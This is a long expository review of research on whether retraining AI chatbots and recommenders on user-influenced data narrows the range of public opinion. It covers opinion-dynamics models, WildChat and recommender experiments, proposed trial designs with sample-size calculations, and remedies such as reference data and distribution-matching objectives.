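Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study what happens when an AI edits posts across a whole social network. They first had nine language models write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models shifted the stance anyway, and those from different developers tended to shift it the same way. In one collection, for example, Gemma 3 moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic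 except atheism. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many users would have accepted the edits. But LinkedIn offered this kind of editing for more than two years before dropping it, and the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left three-quarters of their AI paragraphs unchanged.

The network model extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let h be the weight a resident gives her original opinion. At each step,

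her new opinion = h × her original opinion + (1 − h) × the average of the posts she reads.

In the simplest version, the AI edits every post, so that

post = (1 − b) × the writer's opinion + b × ν,

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. This is how residents of the two cities expressed themselves, except that they now read one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

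If everyone has the same h and influence in the network is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − h) / (h + (1 − h) × b)

times the shift that a single edit of everyone's original opinion would cause. Suppose h is 0.3, b is 0.2 and ν is 3, the middle of the scale. The residents' average is 2.35, so a single edit would move it by 0.13. The network turns this into 0.21. In simulations on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users, where 60% of them used the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect.

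Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse the average, but their equations also determine the spread, which depends on who reads whom. The table shows how much of the original variance remains when h is 0.3 and b is 0.2. The second row includes only the variance between the two camps' averages.

| Who reads whom | Opinions, no AI | Opinions, AI edits every post | Posts, AI edits every post |
|---|---|---|---|
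| Everyone reads everyone equally | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Two camps that read only their own side | 100% | 46% | 30% |

When everyone reads everyone else's posts, people already influence one another so much that the AI doesn't change the spread of opinions they hold and only makes their posts look more uniform. When people are split into camps that don't read each other, the AI is the only influence they share, and it draws their opinions closer together.

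Tsirtsis and colleagues keep ν fixed, so the AI in their model is never retrained. If the developer instead reset ν to the average post after every round, the average opinion would return to 2.35, because nothing outside the population would be pulling on it. This retraining would not undo the narrowing, and the camps would end up just as close together as they do when ν is fixed.

All of this assumes that the AI pulls posts towards ν. But the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study came across as more extreme, which corresponds to an AI that pushes posts away from the middle. The linear version of the model excludes that case. If AI usually does this, separate camps would drift further apart.

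Product decisions also partly determine which way a model pulls people's views. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok explain users' posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced this to a single guideline, which asks for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

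### Reasons to expect less narrowing

Using a model doesn't always make people's writing more alike. In the essay experiment, 28 of the 55 people with access to the model wrote most of the text themselves. Some used it to look things up or get advice, and 12 refused to let it write anything. On the map of meanings, this group's essays were about as scattered as the control group's. These people chose to use the model lightly, though, so they may have had firmer views to begin with.

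A chatbot can also widen the range of views that one person meets. Sourati and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model can produce more perspectives than any single individual, though perhaps fewer than a real group. If a resident has heard only one position on the car ban and a chatbot describes four, her own range grows. But if all 100 residents get the same four, a fifth position that only the shopkeepers hold may go unmentioned, and the city's range could shrink even though every resident feels better informed.

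Developers can ask a model for several viewpoints or have it answer as several characters. According to Sourati and colleagues, this increases the variety of the output, but it remains unclear whether that variety matches the range of opinions people hold. None of the experiments above randomly assigned people to a model that deliberately laid out several positions. This is a serious gap because many chatbots already answer political questions this way, and the results of the autocomplete experiments, which used slanted assistants, may not apply to them.

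AI mediators that help people find common ground are sometimes cited as a reason for hope. They may well be good for a divided city, but if they succeed, people there will hold a narrower range of opinions.

Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effects last, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. One small result suggests that people can recover. When the first participants in the face experiment judged alone, they called 57% of sets sad in the first block and 52% in the later ones, so their bias shrank without any help. Whether opinions drift back like that once people close the chatbot determines which of the two cities they resemble. Researchers could start to find out by contacting the same people again a month later.

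### Several rounds with real people

No published experiment appears to have run several rounds in which people's answers retrained the model used in the next round. Glickman and Sharot come closest. They trained a model on one group's answers and had another group use it, but they did not use the second group's answers for further training.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) tests how people respond when they believe a model is updating on their feedback. Participants worked with an image classifier for three rounds and gave it feedback, and the researchers told some of them that the system would update on that feedback between rounds. The system never updated, because the researchers kept its accuracy constant to isolate the effect of the belief. That is a reasonable thing to study, but without real updates the experiment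 can't show whether repeated retraining narrows the views people express.

Cost is probably not the obstacle to running more rounds. Each stage of the face experiment needed about 50 people and a small network. Five more rounds would take about 250 people in each of three conditions: a network retrained on each group's answers, a network never retrained, and a chain of people for comparison. An opinion experiment would be harder because there is no correct answer to measure against and people already have views. It would also need larger groups, because a view held by 5% of people has only two or three supporters among 50 and could disappear between rounds by chance.

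## Has narrowing been found in real use, and what would a sound test look like?

The experiments on people involved at most one round of retraining. Records of real chatbot use cover longer periods and several versions of a model, but nobody assigned those users at random, and outsiders don't know what the developer trained on.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The most direct evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who tested their lock-in hypothesis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered it through free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes. Users agreed to share their chats and didn't need an OpenAI account. The data contain 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year, during which the chatbots switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

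A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all. Another model picked out the top 2.5% as "value-laden", meaning related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broader clusters above them. "Car ban" and "bus lane" might share a small cluster on city transport, while "car ban" and "baptism" might share only the top cluster, which contains every concept.

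Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts with two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. It divides the size of the whole tree by the size of the smallest cluster that contains both. If R is the average of this ratio over all pairs and N is the number of concepts in the tree, then

lineage diversity = 1 − log R / log N.

In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if the smallest cluster shared by each pair of concepts is the whole tree, 0.5 if that cluster always contains a thousand concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

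Repetition greatly lowers this score. Suppose one concept accounts for 10% of all mentions and the rest are completely unrelated. Then 1% of pairs are identical, and the score drops from 1 to 0.33. An election that many users ask about could therefore lower the score a lot, even if the other 90% of mentions were as varied as before.

The score also reflects the subjects people raise, not the positions they take. A shopkeeper who asks for arguments against a car ban and a cyclist who asks for arguments in favour are both recorded as "car ban". The whole city could come to agree on the ban without changing lineage diversity, so a fall in lineage diversity is at best indirect evidence that opinions have narrowed.

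Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the opposite trends in value-laden concepts.

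They also tested whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched versions. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they had the data to test. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, however, none of the three alternative measures of value-laden diversity fell significantly, and one rose.

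Finally, for the most active 1% of users, they estimated how each version change affected the diversity of a person's own messages, after adjusting for time, language and other factors. The p-value in the table is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if version changes had no effect.

| Measure | Users | Direction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | 197 | Down | 0.50 |
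| Lineage diversity, without templated messages | 272 | Down | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, value-laden (main measure) | 181 | Down | 0.07 |
| Depth in the concept tree, value-laden | 272 | Down | 0.98 |
| Entropy of topics, value-laden | 227 | Down | 0.035 |
| Difference in topics between conversations, value-laden | 227 | Down | 0.030 |

All six estimates are negative, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they come from overlapping sets of the same conversations. Only two are significant at the usual 5% level, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for testing six measures, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

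### Why a bend need not come from retraining

Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change on the day of a model switch probably comes from the switch. But a switch replaces everything about the model at once. If the new version writes longer answers, refuses more requests or is better at programming, people will ask it different things, whether or not OpenAI trained it on their earlier chats. Showing that users' data caused the change would require a comparison with an update trained without such data, and WildChat includes no such update.

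The three switches are also not entirely independent. Two of the new versions, one of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5, have the same date, 25 January, in their names. If the site adopted them around the same time, a single news story or change in the site's audience could have changed both trends.

OpenAI may never have trained on the WildChat conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as people use WildChat much as they use GPT elsewhere. That similarity is doubtful, because *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that the free site may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit content. It also cites research showing that a few very active users account for an unusually large share of the data.

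Some of the "users" are programs. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations because each shared its first 75 characters with more than 75 others, which suggests that someone was using the site as a free service for an app. Including these conversations strengthened the evidence for both falling diversity and downward bends, so automated traffic can look like people narrowing their interests. The problem is worse in a later, larger release, WildChat-4.8M, where *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that templated messages make up 39% of the data and surged after September 2024.

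A simple check would be to repeat the test on dates when the model version did not change. If many of those dates had bends of the same size, the three at the version switches would mean little. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. That seems right, because the study shows that real chat logs are compatible with the hypothesis but does little to distinguish retraining from several more ordinary explanations.

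### Public writing since ChatGPT

Chat logs contain only what people say to a model. If chatbots were narrowing public debate, the narrowing should eventually show up in forum posts and articles too.

*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that AI narrowed conservative speech on Reddit more than progressive speech. The original measure depended on the length of comments, and a measure that didn't showed no such narrowing in six million comments. The two camps did become more alike, but they had stopped converging before ChatGPT was released. The study covers only one pair of forums and could have missed a small effect. The error is still instructive because, as the author notes, other studies make the same choices.

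*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became more varied after language models arrived, with one standard measure up by 18.9%. But identical four-word phrases also became about a tenth more common across papers than in the previous decade. Published text may be less uniform than raw model output because researchers presumably edit what a chatbot gives them, and not all of them use one. These measures of wording don't show whether the researchers' conclusions became more alike.

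### What recommender systems did

Recommender systems were being retrained on behavior they had influenced long before chatbots were. Netflix suggests films, people watch some of them, and the next version learns from what they watched. This is the only comparable feedback loop with a long history of simulations and large experiments on real users. The comparison is imperfect because recommender systems choose among existing items instead of writing new text, and watching a film is not the same as expressing an opinion.

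*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), a simulation by Allison Chaney and two colleagues, predicted that the feedback loop would make users' behaviour more alike with each cycle. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for running such simulations, reproduces their comparison between a recommender trained once and one retrained throughout. That comparison separates the effect of retraining from that of recommendations alone, which the WildChat analysis could not do.

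The prediction depended on how users were paired. The simulation paired users with similar tastes and counted the items each pair had in common. The original paired them by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate it in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first used true tastes instead, a difference of one line of code. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would have, but when users were paired by true tastes, two of the recommenders made them less alike.

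More recent simulations still give different results in different settings. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years, starting from real purchases on Amazon and real listening histories from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases when customers followed every recommendation instead of none. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most about 15%.

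Barlacchi and colleagues emphasise another result, that each person's consumption became less varied over time in every setting. The feedback loop may not be the cause, because the decline was similar at every level of use, including when nobody followed recommendations. The simulated users mostly picked items that were popular or that they had already bought, which may be enough to cause the decline.

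#### Field experiments on what people consume

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never listened to a podcast on the service. Some received personalised podcast recommendations, and others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Among those who listened to any podcast, individual listening was 11.5% less varied with personalised recommendations, but the differences between people's listening were 6.0% greater.

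Another field experiment, which Holtz and colleagues attribute to Lee and Hosanagar, found nearly the reverse. Recommendations left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced variety across the population. If four people who each like a different song all end up listening to the same two, each person hears more songs but the group hears fewer. Narrowing of expressed opinion means less variety across the population, and the two experiments found opposite effects on variety at that level.

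Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during its two-week experiment, so the experiment did not test retraining. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with updates. For 60 days in 2025, Netflix kept some of 8.56 million subscribers on an old version of its recommender while the rest received every improvement. The improved versions spread viewing slightly more evenly across titles. The probability that two randomly chosen plays were of the same title fell by 1.2%, and for two randomly chosen recommendations it fell by 5.7%. Most of the gain went to moderately popular titles, and the least popular half hardly benefited.

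This result contradicts the simple prediction that newer versions always concentrate demand. It doesn't test whether retraining on feedback the model has shaped concentrates demand, because the updates included better model designs, which can find an audience for less popular films. The researchers all worked for Netflix at the time, though few others could have run the experiment.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the loop operates in practice. A short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Late-night use among users assigned to see the clips rose by 14.75% in the campaign week, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. The researchers think this happened because the old recommender had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it lacked data showing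 that they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and one week of it was apparently enough to make the platform recommend more such videos.

#### Field experiments on opinions

Two experiments measured political views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), about 9,000 people used a site resembling YouTube that recommended either videos mostly from one political side or an even mixture. They watched for 23 minutes on average, according to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The recommendations had little effect on their opinions about gun control or the minimum wage.

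Longer exposure had some effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Because this was a minority view, the shift towards it made opinion on this question more varied, raising entropy from 0.71 to 0.81 bits.

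Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had followed conservative activists while using it kept following them. An experiment that takes a chatbot away from regular users could likewise find no change, even if the chatbot had shaped their opinions for years.

### A test of the whole loop

The recommender experiments suggest that researchers testing chatbots would need to recruit people before they had used a chatbot much and randomly assign them to one of four groups.

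| Group | What its members use |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | Nothing |
| Frozen | The same version throughout |
| Updated without users' data | New versions, trained further only on reference data |
| Updated with users' data | New versions, trained further on the group's own chats and ratings as well |

The difference between the last two groups is the effect of retraining on users' data. Comparing the frozen group with people who have no chatbot gives the effect of using one. The third group controls for the many other differences between new and old versions, which are the main weakness of the WildChat analysis.

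A sound test would release new versions to different places on different dates, in random order. If a developer updates a quarter of the towns each month and a transport strike changes everyone's view of cars in March, the strike affects all the towns while the update affects only some. Researchers could then separate the two effects, which they couldn't do if every town got the update on the same date.

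Researchers would ask everyone the same questions privately, without the chatbot, before the first round of retraining and after each one. They would also ask for a public statement, such as a letter to the council, and record who declined to write one. Comparing the private answers with the public statements would show whether people had changed their minds or had only kept quiet or reworded their views. The private survey should include people who have stopped using the chatbot, because they may hold the views that are disappearing from the developer's data.

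Researchers also need to know whether a person or the chatbot wrote each sentence. A text editor that records which sentences the chatbot supplied would give them the synthetic share, s, for each round. They would still need letters from the first group to find out how much of the chatbot's phrasing and argument appears in text written without it.

### How many people it would take

Detecting a change in spread takes many more people than most of these experiments on writing had. If answers are roughly bell-shaped, the logarithm of the variance in a group of n people has a standard error of about √(2/n). The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 2/√n. A 10% fall in variance changes the logarithm by ln 0.9, or −0.105. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

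n = 4 × (2.8 / 0.105)² ≈ 2,800 people per group.

The table applies the formula to other effects. The middle column gives the feedback strength, b, that would produce each fall in variance in the first round of the two-cities model. That round multiplies the variance by (1 − b)².

| Fall in variance | Feedback strength, b | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 11,900 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2,800 |
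| 20% | 0.11 | 630 |
| 36% | 0.20 | 160 |

If b for opinions were as high as 0.2, a modest experiment would be enough to detect the narrowing. Weak feedback that builds up over many rounds is harder to detect. The autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 participants in total, too few to detect a 10% fall reliably even if the researchers had looked for one.

These sample sizes depend somewhat on how opinions are distributed. The 100 residents' answers on the car ban have lighter tails than a bell curve, so an experiment on people with a similar spread of opinions would need only about 1,800 per group. Inconsistent answers are a bigger problem. If half of the measured variance comes from people answering differently from one day to the next, a 10% fall in the variance of their settled views appears as a fall of only 5%, and the experiment needs 11,900 people per group.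 Asking each person twice would let researchers separate differences in settled views from this noise.

Rare views need a separate sample-size calculation. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of people who strongly support a ban takes about 6,700 people per group, while detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900.

People also drop out. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 6,043 people completed the first survey and 4,965 the last, a loss of 18%. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 3,400 people to finish with 2,800. If the strongest supporters of a ban were the most likely to leave, the measured variance would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix that, so the researchers would have to track down some of those who left.

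### When the control group is exposed too

People in the control group don't use the chatbot, but they still read their neighbours' posts, many of which were written with it. Suppose the chatbot reduces the variance of its users' opinions by 10%, and indirect exposure reduces the variance in the control group by 4%. The measured difference is then 1 − 0.90/0.96, or about 6%. Detecting it takes 7,500 people per group, compared with 2,800 for the full 10%. If indirect exposure had as strong an effect as direct use, the experiment would find no difference between the groups, even though opinions had narrowed in both.

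Assigning whole towns instead of individuals limits this contamination, because people mostly read and talk to others nearby. It also reduces statistical power, because residents of a town resemble one another. With 100 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between their squared distances from the average, each town provides about as much information as 50 independently sampled people. The 2,800 people needed per group therefore become about 5,600, spread over 56 towns.

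Towns share national news and the web, so some contamination would remain. Researchers could estimate it by varying the share of residents who get the chatbot, say 10% in some towns and 90% in others, and comparing residents without the chatbot across the two groups of towns. If their opinions are closer together in the 90% towns, the chatbot's influence is spreading through other people.

Shared training data can also contaminate the groups. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, describe experiments in which two recommenders learn from the same data, so each benefits from the other's users. In one test on a large platform, some countries received a recommender that promoted recent content. Among the other countries, engagement with the promoted content was higher where users watched more of the same content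 as users in the treated countries. Randomising by country had reduced the contamination but not removed it.

Their most direct remedy, which the four-group design already requires, is to train each version only on data from its own group. Splitting the data this way leaves each model less to learn from, which can make one version worse than the other for reasons unrelated to the treatment, so the groups should be the same size. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible. For a chatbot, it would also require keeping the participants' public posts out of every group's web data.

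### Estimating feedback strength from successive models

A developer could avoid all this if it could infer b from the models it already has. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough if retraining follows the simple recursion, in which each model is a fixed signal plus b times the previous model. Subtracting each model from the next removes the signal, so each change is b times the change before it.

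If successive models are at 0, 0.4 and 0.64, the changes between them are 0.4 and 0.24. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, which is the correct b. The signal's contribution is then 0.4 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If the developer applies a penalty δ to large predictions, multiplying the ratio by 1 + δ gives b. This test doesn't require the models to have converged or anyone to be kept from using them.

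The subtraction removes the signal only if the signal's contribution is the same in both rounds. Suppose a bad accident makes residents more favourable to the ban, and the contribution rises from 0.4 to 0.5 before the third model. That model is then at 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.74. The ratio becomes 0.34 / 0.4 = 0.85, so the developer overestimates the feedback, which is actually 0.6. If the contribution fell to 0.16 instead, the third model would be at 0.4, the same as the second, and feedback would appear to be zero.

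The closer the models are to settling, the smaller the disturbance needed to cause such an error. With models at 0.9 and 0.94, a rise of 0.01 in the signal's contribution turns 0.6 into 0.85.

Collecting more rounds doesn't help if the outside world changes steadily. Suppose public support rises by 0.05 per round for reasons unrelated to the models. The models go from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.50, and each change equals the last, so the estimate of b is 1 even though there is no feedback. Hardt notes that the ratio also fails when people's responsiveness changes between rounds, which is likely as they get used to a chatbot or learn to distrust it.

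Deploying two models at the same time avoids the problem. Suppose random halves of the city get models at 0.4 and 0.6. With b at 0.6 and a signal contribution of 0.4, their average responses are 0.64 and 0.76. Dividing the difference between the responses, 0.12, by the difference between the models, 0.2, gives 0.6 again. An accident that raised everyone's support by 0.1 would leave the difference in responses unchanged. This method still requires that the two halves not influence each other. It also measures only the pull on average opinion, so the surveys of spread are still necessary.

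### What only developers can supply

Developers know which version answered each person and when, which chats and ratings went into each training run, how they weighted those data, and which reference model and penalty they used. They keep old versions, so they could assign users at random either to a version that stays fixed or to one that keeps being updated. They can also see who stopped using the product. Without these records, an outsider can't tell whether an update was trained on users' data. Qiu and colleagues also think AI companies are best placed to establish cause and effect.

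Developers lack some of the data needed for a sound test. Their logs don't include opinions people give privately without the chatbot, or any data from people who never use it. Someone has to collect this data through surveys, preferably someone who doesn't work for the company whose product is being tested.

Outside researchers can do part of this work without the companies' help. The X experiment didn't need the platform's cooperation because users could choose their own feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the posts people saw on X, and Qiu and colleagues propose a similar extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could use it to measure b under ordinary conditions by giving random groups different answers to the same questions, but they could not use it to retrain the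 chatbot. To do that, they would have to run their own service on a model with downloadable weights and retrain it on what participants write. This would complete the loop for a few thousand people but leave the synthetic share of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini unknown.

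## What would interrupt the loop, and at what cost?

Breaking any one link stops the loop, so a developer could act before anyone has run a conclusive test. Companies are unlikely to stop releasing retrained models, which leaves three places to intervene: the data a developer collects, how it trains on that data, and the model's influence on its users.

### Buying text from outside the loop

Reference data counteract sharpening and the tendency of one popular view to take over the text. Keeping old text only slows the drift, so a developer has to pay for fresh reference data every round.

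*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* includes an algorithm for buying reference data as cheaply as possible. The developer lists the categories to protect, sets a minimum share of the model's output for each, and estimates what an example of each category costs. For a given synthetic share, s, linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the cheapest mix of reference data that meets these minimums. The algorithm repeats this for many values of s and keeps the cheapest result.

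Predicting where retraining will end up is hard, so the algorithm plans for the worst case, in which the model's own output contains nothing from the protected categories. If the categories don't overlap, each one's share of the reference data must then be at least

floor / (1 − s).

The researchers tested this on their ten-class image generator, with a simulated user who preferred aeroplanes. They set a floor of 8% for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which they priced at 25 to 30 units per picture. They priced aeroplanes and cars at 1 unit each, and the other four classes at 11 to 16.

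| Reference data | Share of each round's training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix cost about a third less than the uniform mix that also met the floor. Because the classes are so distinct, the saving is easy to check by hand. Each round used 5,000 pictures, so an 8% floor means 400 pictures of each protected class, which cost 44,000 units in total. The designed mix spent its remaining 43 units on cars. The 80% uniform mix contained the same 400 pictures of each protected class, plus 400 of each of the other six, which cost another 21,600 units.

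The saving comes entirely from buying almost no reference data for classes that aren't on the list. The designed mix contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Under the paper's retraining formula, only the users' favourite among the classes without reference data can last, which here would be aeroplanes. A developer who protected four positions on the car ban this way would leave a fifth, held only by a few shopkeepers, with no support.

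The method also needs a model that reproduces its training data faithfully. In a test on news articles, the researchers wanted GPT-2 to keep world news at 15% of its output. GPT-2 had reached only about 37.5% of the level that theory predicted, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40%. World news then made up about 40% of the training data but only 14.0% of the output, at a cost of 26,250 units per round. An equal mix of the four news categories, with the same total amount of reference data, reached 12.0% and cost 19,688 units. Protecting a category of text may therefore cost much more than calculated, at least with a model this small.

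### Who still counts as unexposed?

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of the rest read text written with its help. People who still avoid chatbots are the obvious source of reference data, but they may differ from everyone else in age, work or politics. Text from before chatbots is free of their influence but contains nothing about a proposal the council made last month.

A more practical definition would depend on the topic. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and code may never have discussed car bans with it, and her views on them are probably her own. The developer could find such people in its logs and ask what they think before the chatbot answers. They would write without help, so the chatbot couldn't reword their opinions, but it might already have persuaded them indirectly through other people's posts.

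Waiting makes letters in favour of a full ban more expensive to collect. If 5% of residents support the ban, the developer has to approach about 20 people to get one such letter. In the earlier example where people adopt the views they last expressed, support fell to 3.3%, so the developer would have to approach about 30. If support falls to zero, the developer can't get one at any budget.

### Training to match a distribution

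Reference data work against a training method that favours the most popular answer. A developer could instead change the method. Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective that would make a model give each answer as often as people prefer it. They solved a differential equation for the extra term that this requires, and it turned out to be essentially entropy. The model then maximises

average reward + entropy of its output,

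where the entropy uses natural logarithms. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. If residents prefer rush-hour restrictions to a full ban by 60 to 40, the model proposes them 60% of the time.

This is equivalent to RLHF with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every possible answer the same probability. As with any fixed reference model, nothing compounds over the rounds as long as people's preferences stay the same, but this one has no slant to pass on to the trained model.

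Because "every possible answer" includes gibberish, Xiao and colleagues applied the entropy term only to answers that resemble natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the distance between the trained model's output and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, but a large mismatch remains.

The objective also balances individual texts rather than the views they express, which are the concern here. Suppose the chatbot can write 100 equally good letters for restrictions and 300 for a full ban, and residents prefer any letter for restrictions to any letter for the ban by 60 to 40. The odds that it argues for restrictions are then 1.5 × 100/300, or 0.5, so only a third of its letters favour them, although most residents do. To fix this, someone would have to sort the letters by view before training.

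Surveys avoid that problem because they already sort opinions into answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes surveys as a key tool for matching a model's answers to those of a population. Private surveys can also pick up views that people no longer express in public.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on the answer distributions from American opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, its average earth mover's distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. Just choosing the best single temperature for the original model lowered its distance to 0.17.

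Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, using 100 people's short answers as the target. On unseen questions, the distance between the model's answers and the public's fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For about a fifth of these questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any of the public's. People mostly ask chatbots for sentences and letters, so these results are probably a better guide to everyday use than the multiple-choice ones.

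As a side effect, the model trained on the game show lost its ability to write creatively, and Jo concludes that the training's effects on unrelated tasks are unpredictable. The only model tested had a billion parameters, so it's hard to know whether a larger one would be affected as much.

### Giving raters a real choice

All of these objectives depend on knowing what people prefer, but raters can choose only from the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how much this limits the data. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The researchers had edited some answers to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of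 their answers were secular and stressed self-expression over security. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Developers usually get several candidate answers by sampling repeatedly from one model. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way included one with traditional values, and raising the temperature didn't reliably help. When researchers instead asked a single model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", that share rose to 60%. The share of sets that included an answer emphasising security rose from 30% to 53%.

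To test whether this affected training, the researchers fine-tuned models to steer them towards each kind of value. When the training answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned model beat the original about half the time, no better than chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, it won about 70–90% of comparisons. A version of GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so this shows that the training data contained a learnable signal, but not that people would find the models more representative.

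This remedy is very effective in the 60/40 example, where restrictions took over because residents increasingly saw two drafts for the same proposal. If every pair contains one draft for restrictions and one for the ban, 60% of picks go to restrictions in every round, and the model stays at 60%. If only half the pairs are guaranteed to be mixed, the equation is the same as when half the training data is fresh human text, and restrictions settle at 65%, so the developer gets the benefit of reference data without having to find people who haven't been exposed to the model.

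The main cost is paying people to compare answers. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people who earned $28 to $90 an hour. Ordinary users could provide similar data for free if a chatbot sometimes showed them several answers, but many would have to read an answer they didn't want.

Varied displays and distribution matching both reproduce people's current preferences, so neither is a complete defence if the model is changing those preferences. Suppose, in the drifting-tastes model, that the output matches the residents' preferences perfectly each round, starting at 60/40, and their tastes move a fifth of the way towards the output (b = 0.2). If their choices are mild (τ = 1), their preference fades towards 50/50, which keeps plenty of variety but is no longer what they originally wanted. If their choices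 are sharp (τ = 5), restrictions reach 94% after ten rounds and settle at 99%. In this example, a view can be lost when τ is above 2, even with perfect matching, because the model is matching preferences it has changed.

### Reducing the model's influence

A developer could try to lower b directly by having the chatbot present several positions instead of recommending one. Tomašev and colleagues list this approach, called Overton pluralism, among the main ways to build models for people who disagree. Whether it preserves variety depends on how readers respond to the positions they are shown.

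The chatbot could describe all the positions on the car ban in every answer, in the proportions that residents hold them. If each resident then moves a fifth of the way towards the average of what she reads, the variance still falls to 64% of its original value in the first round, just as it would if the chatbot recommended a single compromise. If instead one resident in five adopts one of the listed positions outright, choosing in proportion to its popularity, the spread stays the same. No experiment described here shows which of these is closer to how people respond. There may also be a commercial cost, since many writers preferred AI drafts that exaggerated their opinions over drafts that were more accurate.

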